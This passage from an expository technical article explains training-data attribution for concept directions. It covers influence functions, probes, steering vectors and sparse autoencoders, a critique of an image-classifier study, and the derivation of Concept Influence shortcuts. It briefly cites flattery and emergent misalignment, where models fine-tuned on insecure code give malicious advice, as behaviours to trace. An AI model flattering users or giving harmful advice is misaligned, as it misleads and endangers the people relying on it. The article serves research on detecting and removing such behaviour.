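# Attributing a model's internal concepts to its training data

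## Training-data attribution and the choice of what to measure

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a chosen property of a trained model. A language model learns its behaviour from a very large, general collection of text during pretraining, then usually from a much smaller set of examples during fine-tuning. When the model flatters its users or gives dangerous medical advice, its developers may want to know which texts caused this, so that they can remove them, rewrite them or at least understand what the model generalised from. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists debugging, selecting training data and compensating rights holders as uses.

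Most attribution work measures how training examples affect the likelihood of a particular piece of text. A smaller line of work instead measures how they affect a value computed inside the model that is meant to track how strongly a concept, such as flattery or malice, is present in its computation. Researchers hope the resulting ranking of training examples will reflect the concept rather than the wording of one response.

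### The counterfactual question

Attribution replaces the loose word "responsible" with a counterfactual question: how would the model differ if this example had been missing from the training data, or had counted for more? Leave-one-out measures the effect of removal by training on everything, training again without the example, and comparing the two models. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) instead frames the question in terms of adding a second copy of the example. For small changes, the effects of adding and removing are equal and opposite.

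*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) formalizes training-data attribution by giving every training example a weight that multiplies its loss during training. The loss is a number that is higher when the model predicts the example worse. A weight of one means ordinary training, zero leaves the example out, and two has the same effect on the training objective as including it twice. A learning algorithm turns the full list of weights into parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that make up the model. A measurement function then turns the parameters into one number. The goal of attribution is to predict how that number changes with the weights without retraining the model. Measuring each example's effect directly would take one training run per example, which is impractical for a large language model.

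Randomness in training also makes attribution harder. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) stress in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that the same data can yield different models, because training usually starts from random parameters and visits the examples in random order. The difference between a run with an example and a run without it therefore reflects both the example's effect and chance. Averaging over many runs estimates the example's expected effect under the training procedure. Ilyas and Engstrom instead fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, and ask how one particular model would have turned out if the training examples had been weighted differently.

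### Likelihood and concept score

The investigator chooses a measurement function to specify what needs explaining. Gradient-based methods require little of this function except that it be differentiable, meaning that a tiny change in the model's parameters changes its value at a definite rate. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) cautions that some choices work better than others in practice, even though the derivation excludes none of them.

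For language models the usual choice is the log-likelihood of a response, which Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, adopt. Take a prompt x and a response y consisting of tokens (words or fragments of words) y₁, y₂ and so on. With θ for the parameters, the measurement function is

f(θ) = log p(y | x; θ) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

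The model predicts one token at a time, so the log-probability of the whole response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, each conditional on everything before it. The loss on the response is the negative of this sum.

The alternative is a concept score:

f(θ) = v · h(x; θ)

Here x is the text the model is processing, which may include a response. The hidden activation h(x; θ) is the vector, often several thousand numbers long, that the model computes for x at an intermediate layer. The concept direction v is a vector of the same length that the investigator takes to stand for a concept, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. When the parameters θ change, h changes but v stays fixed. The investigator must also choose a layer and which token positions to use, since the model computes a separate activation at each layer and token. Sadeghi and Becker (2026),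 in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use the activation at the last token of a text, while *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses an average over the tokens of the response.

The two functions differ in the sum. Suppose a model responds to a mediocre business plan with "What a brilliant idea, your customers will love it," and an investigator wants to know where the flattery came from. If the investigator measures log-likelihood, the target has separate terms for "brilliant", "customers" and even the comma. The formula doesn't distinguish the terms that express flattery from the incidental ones. A training example about customer service can score well because it makes "customers" more probable after "your". An example that taught the model to flatter in other words ("You have a rare gift for this") may score below zero if it made "brilliant" less probable. How often this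 distorts real rankings is an empirical question.

A concept score has no term for any individual word, but wording still affects it because x is a text and its words shape h(x; θ). Using this score also makes the attribution depend on v. If v tracks enthusiasm and not flattery, the attribution will turn up examples that teach enthusiasm.

### The influence function and its sign

An influence function estimates the effect of reweighting an example from gradients, with no retraining. The idea comes from the robust statistics of the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. The derivation is short. Add to the average training loss a small extra weight ε on the loss of example z. At the parameters that minimise this total, its gradient is zero. As ε changes the minimum moves, but the gradient there has to stay zero, and differentiating that condition gives

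H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The chain rule then carries the movement of the parameters over to the measurement:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The rightmost factor is the gradient of the loss on z, with one entry per parameter. It points in the direction in which the model would get worse at predicting z. More weight on z pushes the parameters the opposite way, which is why the formula has a minus sign. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the step in directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving that way would quickly raise the average training loss, and enlarges it where the loss is nearly flat. The remaining factor, ∇f, is the gradient of the measurement, or how much f would change with a small change in each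 parameter. The whole product is positive when more weight on z raises f.

A small example shows how the signs work. Let the training data be the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, let the model have a single parameter θ, and let the loss on a number z be ½(θ − z)². The best θ is the average, 3, and the Hessian is 1. The measured quantity f is θ itself, so ∇f = 1. The gradient of the loss on the example 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so its influence is −(1)(1)(−3) = +3, which is positive because giving the 6 more weight raises the average. Removing one of N examples corresponds to ε = −1/N, here −1/4, so the predicted change is −0.75. The true change is −1, because the average of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. The formula gets the sign right but underestimates the size of the change, because it is a linear approximation to a nonlinear response.

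When the measurement is log-likelihood, ∇f is minus the gradient of a loss, so the two minus signs cancel and a training example whose gradient resembles that of the query response gets a positive score. With a concept score there is no second minus sign, and a positive influence means that more weight on z raises the concept score. Papers use different sign conventions, and reading a ranking with the wrong one reverses it. Sindlinger and colleagues define influence as the effect of giving an example less weight, which flips the sign, and other papers use the formula for more weight but omit its minus sign.

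Only ∇f depends on what one measures. In practice, a program computes H⁻¹∇f once and then takes its dot product with the gradient of each training example, so replacing a likelihood with a concept score changes one vector and leaves the rest of the computation the same. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) make this replacement in *Concept Influence* and name their method after it.

Language models do not meet the assumptions behind the derivation. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, many different parameter settings fit the data equally well, and the Hessian can be flat or even curve downwards in some directions, so its inverse may not exist or may be misleading. Grosse and colleagues therefore use a related matrix, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which never curves downwards, and add a small constant to the curvature in every direction (damping). The result is a slightly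 different estimate, of where the parameters would go if z counted for more while a penalty kept the model's outputs and parameters close to their present values. This local estimate need not match the result of a full retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues justify influence functions differently, as a limit of differentiating through the steps of training, which does not require a bowl-shaped loss.

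The other obstacle is the Hessian's size, since it has a row and a column for every parameter. Grosse and colleagues use EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which treats the network's layers as independent and builds each layer's block of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. It then re-estimates the curvature along the axes that these smaller matrices define, so inverting the result only requires dividing by one number per axis.

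*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) approximates the model as linear near its final parameters, multiplies each example's gradient by a random matrix to compress it, and applies a leave-one-out formula from logistic regression to the compressed gradients. It repeats this for several models, each trained on a different random subset of the data, and combines the results to reduce the effect of randomness in any one run.

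### Three ways to read a concept

Concept scores rely on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as an approximate equation in which the activation is a sum of directions, one for each property of the text, each multiplied by how strongly that property is present. Researchers can estimate such a direction in several ways.

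A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on hidden activations. The investigator collects labeled texts, such as true and false statements, records the activation h for each, and fits a vector w and a constant b so that w · h + b separates the labels. The vector w can then serve as v, and b can be ignored because it doesn't affect the gradient. Because a probe is trained on labels, this method can find only concepts that someone thought to label.

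A steering direction is a vector that changes the model's behaviour when someone adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model is writing. A common way to compute one is to average the activations over texts that show the concept and subtract the average over texts that lack it, which doesn't require a classifier. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this method for persona vectors, which are steering directions for character traits. The same vector can also be used to measure the concept, because its dot product with a new activation is a concept score.

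A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without labels. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In the standard form, the strength of dictionary feature i is

zᵢ = ReLU(uᵢ · h + bᵢ)

where uᵢ and bᵢ are a learned vector and constant, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. (Some SAEs use another rule, such as keeping only the few largest values.) Each feature also has an output direction, which the network multiplies by zᵢ when it rebuilds the activation, and which can serve as a concept direction in its own right. People decide what a feature stands for afterwards, typically by looking at texts that activate it. The ReLU has a consequence for attribution. While a feature is active, its strength is an ordinary linear score with v = uᵢ. While it is inactive, the function is flat, its gradient is zero, and every training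 example gets an influence of exactly zero. The investigator therefore has to measure the feature on texts where it fires.

### Detecting a concept and causing behaviour

The direction that best detects a concept in a model's activations may be a poor direction for steering the model. For example, suppose an activation has two entries, where the first holds the concept plus some unrelated fluctuation and the second holds only that fluctuation. The best detector subtracts the second entry from the first to cancel the fluctuation, so its direction is (1, −1). But texts with and without the concept differ, on average, only in the first entry, so the difference of means is (1, 0). Steering with the detector's direction would also push down the second entry, which has nothing to do with the concept. Sadeghi and Becker describe the general case, in which the best linear detector corrects the difference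 of means for how widely activations vary within each group. This correction improves detection but can turn the vector away from a useful steering direction.

A deeper worry than geometry is that a probe may pick up information in the activation that later layers never use. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) argue in *Decodability is Not Causality* that a probe's accuracy shows only that the concept can be decoded, and that a claim about what drives behaviour needs an intervention. Shi and colleagues place the same distinction on a six-level scale of claims, with statistical encoding at the bottom and causal use near the top.

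An influence function with a probe as its target estimates which training examples raise the probe's reading, but not whether those examples also change what the model writes. A steering direction is a better target in this respect, because adding it to the model's activations does change the output. However, training can change activations in ways that adding a vector does not reproduce.

### Checking an attribution

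The direct way to check an attribution is to retrain the model. The investigator ranks the training examples, removes, adds or alters those at the top, trains again and measures the change. For a fair comparison, the investigator also retrains with an equally large random set removed, because shrinking the dataset changes a model whichever examples are removed, and repeats the training to see how much the result varies by chance. Kowal and colleagues test both ends of the ranking, discarding the highest-scoring examples in one case and the lowest-scoring in the other. When the target is a concept score, the investigator has to measure the model's behaviour after retraining, because measuring the same score again would leave any fault in the concept direction undetected.

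Park and colleagues use a broader variant, the linear datamodeling score. They train models on many random subsets of the data, predict each model's measurement by adding up the scores of the examples in its subset, and compute the rank correlation between predictions and results. This tests the scores across the whole dataset, whereas removing the top-ranked examples tests only the scores at the top. Other benchmarks, described in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), skip retraining and check whether a method ranks known supporting examples first. This takes less compute but assumes that the model learned a fact from the examples that state it.

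Behaviour such as flattery has no obvious unit, and most studies of it rely on an LLM judge, a language model that scores text against a rubric. *Persona Vectors in Games* and Kowal and colleagues both use judges that rate a trait from 0 to 100. A judge can grade thousands of free-form answers, but its scores depend on the wording of the rubric and the blind spots of the judging model. The score is also awkward to use as a measurement function because the model under study samples its answer one discrete token at a time, which leaves no direct gradient from the score back to the parameters. Studies therefore usually rank training examples with a differentiable measure and use the judge only after retraining.

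Much of the testing concerns emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow flawed data. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, and Kowal and colleagues name insecure code and bad medical advice as examples of such data. A model fine-tuned on programs with security holes may go on to give malicious advice about a family quarrel. The investigator knows which data went in and can check a ranking against it, but the harmful answer and the examples behind it may share hardly any words. With a likelihood target, the investigator looks for the programs that made that particular advice more probable, word by word, whereas a concept target is used to find the programs that raised a reading of malice.

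## An early test: which images taught a classifier a concept

Researchers were tracing concepts to training data before the work on emergent misalignment. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) combined linear probes with data attribution to study which training images mattered for a concept in an image classifier's hidden layers. The study is now mainly of historical interest because its networks were small and language-model researchers have taken a different route. Its main result, that removing the images identified as important changed nothing, is harder to interpret than it looks.

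### From a probe to a ranking of images

Konz and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, on a random tenth of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained 20 networks from different random seeds, though using five gave similar results. The networks reached about 45% accuracy at naming the category, which the researchers judged good enough for concepts to have formed.

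They then chose a hidden layer, froze the network up to that point, and fitted a linear probe for the concept. The frozen layers and the probe together form a small yes/no classifier. TRAK, the compressed-gradient method of Park and colleagues, estimates how much each of the network's training images affects this classifier's predictions. Write τ(x, z) for the score of training image z on the prediction for validation image x. The concept score of z is then the average over the network's whole validation set V:

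τ_c(z) = (1/|V|) Σₓ τ(x, z)

The first concept was snakes, which cover 17 ImageNet categories. The probe's training set contained all 2,187 snake images from the network's training data and an equal number of other images, with 170 more images for validation. The second concept was a transition from high to low spatial frequency, where fine detail such as fur meets a smooth area. Ludwig Schubert and colleagues had described neurons that respond to such transitions in another classifier, InceptionV1. Konz and colleagues collected the ImageNet images that activated those neurons most strongly and added random images as negatives, which gave them 362 images for training the probe and 20 for validating it.

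TRAK also requires a label for every image it scores. Konz and colleagues used one of their probes to label every training and validation image as showing the concept or not. Park and colleagues derive TRAK for a model whose parameters minimise the same loss that the method uses, but these networks had trained on ImageNet's categories, not on the probe's labels. When the network trained on a photograph of a teapot, the loss pushed it towards "teapot", but the gradient in the attribution pushes towards "no snake". The scores therefore estimate what each image would have contributed to a task the network never trained on. An ordinary influence function with a concept target avoids this mismatch because it keeps the gradient of the real training loss.

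The averaging is also a problem for the snake concept. Only 85 of the roughly 5,000 validation images are from snake categories, so the average mostly reflects how a training image affects the probe's output on pictures of other things. Konz and colleagues say the work needs better aggregation methods.

### What the top-ranked images showed

The top-ranked images changed with the layer. ResNet-18 groups most of its layers into four blocks, named layer1 to layer4. For a snake probe at layer1, the highest-scoring images had textures common on snakes, while for probes deeper in the network they showed whole snakes. A probe near the very start of the network could barely detect snakes, and accuracy rose with depth, which makes sense because the networks were trained to name snake species at their output.

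The probe could detect spatial-frequency transitions through most of the network, most clearly in the middle, and its accuracy fell after layer3. Konz and colleagues suggest that later layers combine the transitions into more complex concepts related to the categories. The top-ranked images included pomegranate seeds against a flat background and the stitching on a baseball next to its smooth casing. Some of the lowest-ranked images also contained transitions, so the ranking did not depend only on whether an image showed the concept.

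The researchers also trained sparse probes, which can use only a few entries of the activation. Halfway through training, they set all but the k largest weights to zero and held those weights at zero from then on. Sparse probes were less accurate, and at layer3 they produced a different ranking for snakes. Almost all of the images displayed from either end of that ranking had a honeycomb-like texture that resembles snake scales. The labels may explain why such images appeared at both ends. If the labelling probe marks a honeycomb as a snake, training on that image would make the classifier more likely to classify scaly textures as snakes. Any other label would have the opposite effect. For spatial frequency, a probe with a single nonzero weight gave the same top images as the full probe, but probes with somewhat more nonzero weights gave different ones.

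These observations come from looking at a handful of images per layer. They fit the common view that early layers represent textures and later layers represent objects, but an image can look plausible and rank at the top without having had much effect on training.

### Removing the top-ranked images

For a more direct test, Konz and colleagues removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images with the highest concept scores and retrained the networks. They then fitted new probes at layer3, where the two concepts were most detectable on average. Probe accuracy did not change for either concept, even when they removed 10,000 images, about 8% of the training data. Sparse probes also stayed accurate, though the researchers had thought they might be more sensitive to the removals.

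Konz and colleagues concluded that the features behind a concept come from many of its examples rather than a special few. On a December 2023 poster, they called concept learning "convergent", meaning that it withstands the removal of examples and gives consistent results across training runs.

They also argued that the result was not surprising, because most images in the probe's training set had similar attribution scores, and if all of them matter about equally, removing a fraction should do little. But scores can be similar for other reasons. In the last step of TRAK, Park and colleagues set small scores to zero, because Andrew Ilyas and others had found in 2022 that a single prediction often depends on only a few training examples. If those few differ from one validation image to the next, averaging over 5,000 validation images will even out the scores. The mismatched labels may also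 have kept TRAK from finding the images that mattered. A nearly random ranking would have produced the same null result, and accuracy did not fall in any of the reported removals. A fall would have been a sign that the ranking was informative.

Konz and colleagues do not report how many of the 10,000 removed images showed snakes. If the ranking put snakes first, the removal took out all 2,187 snake images, so the new networks could not have learned the concept from snakes. If the ranking mixed snakes with honeycombs and other textures, most of the snake images may have stayed in, and the result may only mean that the remaining ones were enough to teach the concept.

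### Probes can recover a concept that the network never trained on

Konz and colleagues removed images from the networks' training data but not from the probe's, so after each removal the new probe still learned from all 2,187 labelled snakes. A network that has learned to represent scales and curved outlines from other pictures may already compute every feature the probe needs, and the probe can learn from its own examples how to combine them to detect snakes.

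Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of chosen data from a trained model. In a study of it, *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers from scratch without any images of certain classes. As expected, the networks never named the missing classes. The researchers then fitted a linear probe to the last hidden layer using the full dataset, including the withheld classes, and measured how often the probe recognised those classes.

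| Dataset | Classes withheld | Probe accuracy on these classes, network trained on everything | Probe accuracy on these classes, network trained without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 of 10 | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 of 10 | 94.0% | 67.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 of 100 | 75.0% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 of 100 | 75.9% | 60.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1 of 200 | 60.8% | 46.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20 of 200 | 66.1% | 30.4% |

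Gao and colleagues attribute the recovery largely to learned features being useful for classes outside the training data. In one case the probe recognised the withheld class more often than when the network had trained on it. But withholding 20 classes from Tiny-ImageNet cut accuracy by more than half, so a refitted probe can detect the loss of a concept's examples when the loss is large and the task is hard.

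*Forgotten but Recognizable* (Cai, Kim and Joo, 2026) found the same recovery with ResNet-18, the network that Konz and colleagues used. On CIFAR-100, a refitted probe recognised withheld classes 75.5% of the time, compared with 4.6% for a probe on a randomly initialised network. The probe therefore relied on features that the network had learned from the other classes. Cai and colleagues also fitted a yes/no probe to separate 20 withheld classes from the rest, which is closer to the snake task. They measured it by AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive image above a random negative one, where guessing gives 50%. The AUC was 96.4% when the network had trained on all the classes and 89.8% when it had trained without those 20. Removing every example of those classes lowered the AUC by less than seven points, so the effect of removing only some of them could be very hard to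 see.

This evidence undermines only part of the diffuse reading. If the snake probe relied on general features, there may still have been no small set of images essential to those features. But the claim that the features came from many examples *of the concept* is unsupported, since the networks may not have needed any snakes. The retraining test does not show what the network learned from the snake images that it did not learn from other pictures. Konz and colleagues could have narrowed this down by fitting the same probe to a network trained without any snakes and to an untrained network. The two accuracies would have given a scale for judging the unchanged result.

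Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) name Konz and colleagues' study as the closest to their own, but in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* they removed images only from the probe's training data, not the network's. They probed a gorilla-recognition model for the animals' sex, then removed all the images of one gorilla at a time and refitted the probe. The best probe had an AUC of 91% on gorillas that neither the probe nor the fine-tuned model had trained on, and no single removal changed the AUC by more than 1.6 points. Gorillas that looked ambiguous, mostly maturing males, contributed most to the probe's direction, yet removing some of the most influential animals would have improved the probe. An animal can therefore contribute heavily to a concept direction without being necessary for it. A stricter version of either experiment would remove the same images from both the network's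 training data and the probe's.

Even a probe that keeps its accuracy may be detecting something other than the concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted ordinary probes for 148 concepts in ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18. For each concept, they then trained a second probe whose positive examples were images that lacked the concept but that the first probe had flagged. The second probes were trained without any examples of the concept, yet they detected it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. A refitted snake probe might likewise keep much of its accuracy by detecting sand or leaf litter, even if the retrained network represented snakes less well.

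Konz and colleagues did check whether the spatial frequency probe might be using one such shortcut, simply detecting the edges of objects. They trained new probes to distinguish high-to-low frequency transitions from ordinary boundaries and curves, and these reached about 75 to 90% accuracy, depending on the layer. This is some evidence that the networks represent the two differently. The original probe could still have relied on edges, though, because it only had to distinguish transitions from random images.

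### Twenty validation images

The small validation set also weakens the spatial-frequency result. It had only 20 images, so a probe's accuracy could only change in steps of five percentage points. Konz and colleagues note that, for a given network, the probes had identical accuracy at every removal size, and they attribute this to the small set. They averaged over five networks, which allows finer steps but adds no new images. If a probe gets 18 of the 20 images right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 68% to 99%. The test could therefore have detected a collapse of the concept but missed a moderate decline. The check against edges also used 20 validation images.

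The snake result is stronger evidence on this point. With 170 validation images, each image changes the measured accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points, and the standard error at 90% accuracy is a little over two points. A large drop would therefore have been visible, unless the refitted probe could compensate for it.

Accuracy also hides changes in confidence, because an image counts as correct whether the probe gives the right answer a probability of 51% or 99%. Konz and colleagues' appendix points to a finer measure, the probe's raw output. Suppose the activations and probe directions of two networks differ only by the same rotation U, so that h₁ = U h₂ and v₁ = U v₂. Rotating two vectors together does not change their dot product, so v₁ · h₁ = v₂ · h₂, and the raw outputs are comparable across networks even if the directions look unrelated. Averaging those outputs over the concept images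 before and after a removal could have revealed a weakening too small to change any answers.

Konz and colleagues fitted a new probe to every retrained network because a direction found in one network may mean nothing in another trained from different random initial weights. Kowal and colleagues, in later work on language models, instead rank training examples against a fixed concept direction and judge each retrained model by the text it generates.

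## Influence on a concept direction: the formula and its shortcuts

Concept Influence, which Kowal and colleagues published in February 2026, is an influence function whose measurement is a concept score. They simplify it in steps to derive two scores that need much less compute, projection difference and vector filter. After the last step, the score no longer depends on the text showing the behaviour the investigator set out to explain.

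### Replacing one gradient

Concept Influence starts from the same kind of query text x as an ordinary influence function, a prompt with a response, but measures the concept score v · h(x; θ) on it instead of the response's log-likelihood. With h taken at a chosen layer ℓ, the influence of a training example z is

I(z) = −∇(v · h(x; θ))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

As before, examples that strengthen the concept get positive scores. Doubling the length of v doubles every score, so only the direction of v affects the ranking.

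Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, give the same formula, including the minus sign, for any differentiable measurement. Kowal and colleagues include the minus sign in their general definition but omit it from the Concept Influence equation and the equations that follow. Read literally, those equations give negative scores to the examples that strengthen the concept. Later in the derivation, Kowal and colleagues replace a loss gradient with a quantity that points the opposite way, which restores the sign, though they don't mention this. The final shortcuts therefore give higher scores to examples that should strengthen the concept, as intended.

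Kowal and colleagues use the fine-tuned model's own responses as query texts. An LLM judge scores the responses for the trait, and the researchers average the gradients over the few that score highest. Their ordinary influence functions use the same responses but measure something different on them. The researchers compute the concept score at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B and layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, two open-weight language models.

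### A one-layer example

A single-layer model shows what the replacement changes. Let h = Wx, where the input x has three entries, the activation h has two, and the parameters are the six entries of the matrix W. Suppose the entries of x record whether a text is about business, whether it contains a poem, and whether it asks for an opinion. The first entry of h represents flattery, and the second represents talk about customers.

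The query is a business plan whose writer asks for an opinion, so its input is q = (1, 0, 1). The concept direction for flattery is v = (1, 0). Each training example has an input x and a push p, which is the negative gradient of the example's loss with respect to h. Training on the example moves its own activation in the direction of p.

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to W has −pᵢxⱼ in row i and column j, and the gradient of the query's concept score has vᵢqⱼ. If the Hessian is the identity matrix, the influence is minus the sum of the products of matching entries:

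I(z) = Σᵢⱼ (vᵢqⱼ)(pᵢxⱼ) = (v · p)(q · x)

The first factor is how far the example pushes along the concept direction. The second is how much its input overlaps with the query's input.

An ordinary influence function gives the same product, but with v replaced by the gradient of the response's log-likelihood with respect to h. Suppose this output direction is (0.6, 0.8), so that more flattery makes the response more likely, and more talk about customers has an even larger effect. Three training examples then score as follows.

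| Training example | Input x | Push p | Likelihood target | Concept target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: business text about customers | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0 |
| B: flattering reply to a poet who asks for an opinion | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 1 |
| C: flattering reply to a poem alone | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The likelihood target ranks A above B, and the concept target reverses that order. A only makes the model talk more about customers, which raises the probability of this response but is unrelated to flattery.

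C pushes towards flattery as strongly as B, yet it scores zero on both targets. Its input is nonzero only in the second entry, so training on it changes only the second column of W. The query's second entry is zero, so this change would leave the query's activation the same, and zero is the correct score. The concept target replaces only the output side of the product, so input similarity matters as much as before. Concept Influence therefore favours examples that taught the model to flatter on texts like the query, which may be a narrower set than all the examples that taught it to flatter.

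Averaging over several queries picks out a wider range of training examples. If we add a second query with input (1, 1, 0), a business plan that comes with a poem, the average query input becomes (1, 0.5, 0.5). C's score rises to 0.5, while B's stays at 1.

### From one layer to a language model

For a linear layer in a language model, *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) writes the product of two texts' gradients as a sum over all pairs of tokens, one from each text. Each term applies the one-layer formula to one pair, multiplying the similarity of the layer's inputs at the two tokens by the similarity of the gradients at its outputs.

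With a concept target, the output-side gradient at layer ℓ, where the investigator reads the concept, is v for every query. In earlier layers, the gradient is v backpropagated through the network, so it depends on the query's activations. The query's wording can therefore affect the output side as well, except at layer ℓ.

The input similarity may be an obstacle, since related factors shape gradients in ordinary attribution. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) found in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* that loss gradients align when two sets of questions share an answer format, such as multiple choice, but hardly align when they share only the task.

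The activation at layer ℓ does not depend on the parameters of later layers, so the gradient of the concept score with respect to those parameters is zero. Because EK-FAC treats layers as independent, multiplying by H⁻¹ leaves those zeros in place. Suppose fine-tuning leaves the model's internal representation of flattery unchanged but alters the later layers so that the model flatters more. Concept Influence would give the responsible examples no credit for this change. A likelihood target could, because the probability of a response depends on every layer.

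Kowal and colleagues simplify further to save memory. They estimate the EK-FAC matrices from 5,000 training examples by default, and they compute influence only through the self-attention layers, which move information between tokens. They report that these layers perform similarly to the other main type of layer and use much less memory. They also tried using only every fifth or sixth attention layer. The resulting scores correlated above 0.9 with the full scores in almost all settings, but only at 0.6 to 0.7 for the medical-advice and grade-school mathematics data, so their main results use every attention layer.

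### Setting the Hessian to the identity

The derivation of the shortcuts needs one more piece of notation. Let J_q be the matrix that records how each entry of the query's activation at layer ℓ changes with each parameter up to that layer, and let J_z be the same matrix for the training text. The gradient of the concept score is then J_qᵀv. The gradient of the training loss is −J_zᵀp, where p is again the push, now at layer ℓ. Concept Influence becomes

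I(z) = vᵀ J_q H⁻¹ J_zᵀ p

(This treats each text as having a single activation. With several tokens, the right-hand side is a sum over them.) Replacing H with the identity matrix gives

I(z) ≈ vᵀ M p, where M = J_q J_zᵀ

This expression is exactly the rate at which the query's concept score would change, per unit of step size, if the model took one tiny step of plain gradient descent on z alone. TracIn, an older attribution method, adds up such products over checkpoints saved during training. Replacing the Hessian therefore changes what is measured, from the effect of letting the parameters settle with more weight on z to the effect of a single step on z.

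The difference lies in how the rest of the training data responds. In the one-layer example, let the loss be half the squared distance between the activation and a target. The Hessian then depends only on the training inputs, and the influence is

I(z) = (v · p)(qᵀ A⁻¹ x)

where entry (i, j) of A is the average product of input entries i and j over the training data. If every entry has an average square of 1 and no two entries tend to occur together, A is the identity and the earlier scores stand. Now suppose that poems and requests for an opinion often occur together, with an average product of 0.5. B's score falls from 1 to 0.67, and C's goes from 0 to −0.67.

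C's negative score makes sense. More weight on C strengthens the link from poems to flattery. The model would then flatter too much on the many texts that contain both a poem and a request for an opinion, so refitting those texts weakens the link from opinion requests to flattery. The query has an opinion request but no poem, so the model flatters its writer less. A single gradient step on C leaves out this readjustment.

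It is unclear how much dropping the Hessian matters in a large model. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on 8-by-8-pixel images of handwritten digits and computed influence with five versions of the curvature matrix, from the exact Hessian down to K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without its final correction. They compared the scores with the results of retraining on random subsets, which took about 5,000 training runs per setting. More accurate curvature gave better attribution, though the gaps narrowed as training neared convergence. EK-FAC, which the full version of Concept Influence uses, ranked fourth, so even the full version is a compromise. The study did not test replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix. Its results suggest that this would do worse still, but the networks were tiny and the study did not measure influence on a concept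 direction.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, compared scores with and without the Hessian in language models of up to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned seven base models on five datasets each and scored 1,000 training documents for each pairing of model and dataset, using ordinary loss gradients as the target. The rank correlation between Hessian-adjusted scores and plain gradient products was negligible. Yet the scores from one method could often be used to predict which of two random documents the other method ranked higher. They infer that the Hessian changes the scores systematically while preserving information about which of two documents matters more.

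Their pairwise test counts a completely reversed ranking as completely predictable. For each query, it fits a weight that turns differences in one method's scores into predictions about the other's order, and this weight can be negative. If two methods predict each other's order well but their rank correlation averages out near zero, they probably agree in some cases and rank documents in opposite orders in others. In the reversed cases, anyone who removes the top-ranked documents would be removing the wrong end of the list.

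### Removing the query

The matrix M still links the query to the training text. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) calls a matrix built from a network's gradients at two inputs the empirical neural tangent kernel, and describes it as reflecting a notion of similarity that changes as the network trains. In the one-layer example, M is q · x times the identity matrix. A deeper network adds contributions from its earlier layers, so M can change the push's direction as well as rescale it.

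Computing M's effect requires gradients with respect to all the parameters involved, for every training example. Kowal and colleagues avoid this by setting M to the identity as well, which leaves

I(z) ≈ v · p

The formula no longer includes the query. In the one-layer example, this is the same as assuming that every training input has an overlap of 1 with the query. A still scores 0 and B still scores 1, but C now also scores 1, even though training on it would not change the query's flattery.

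The simplification can also give the wrong sign. If C's input were (−1, 1, 0), its overlap with the query would be −1. Training on C would then lower the query's flattery by as much as training on B raises it, but v · p would still be 1.

Whether C's new score is an error depends on the investigator's goal. C is the wrong example to show someone who wants to know why the model flattered this entrepreneur, but probably a right one for someone who wants to remove flattery from a dataset, a search that the query would have restricted. In the one-layer model, v · p is proportional to the effect that training on an example would have on that same example's concept score. It does not measure the example's effect on flattery in general, because the information about whether the effect carries over to other texts was in M.

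### Projection difference

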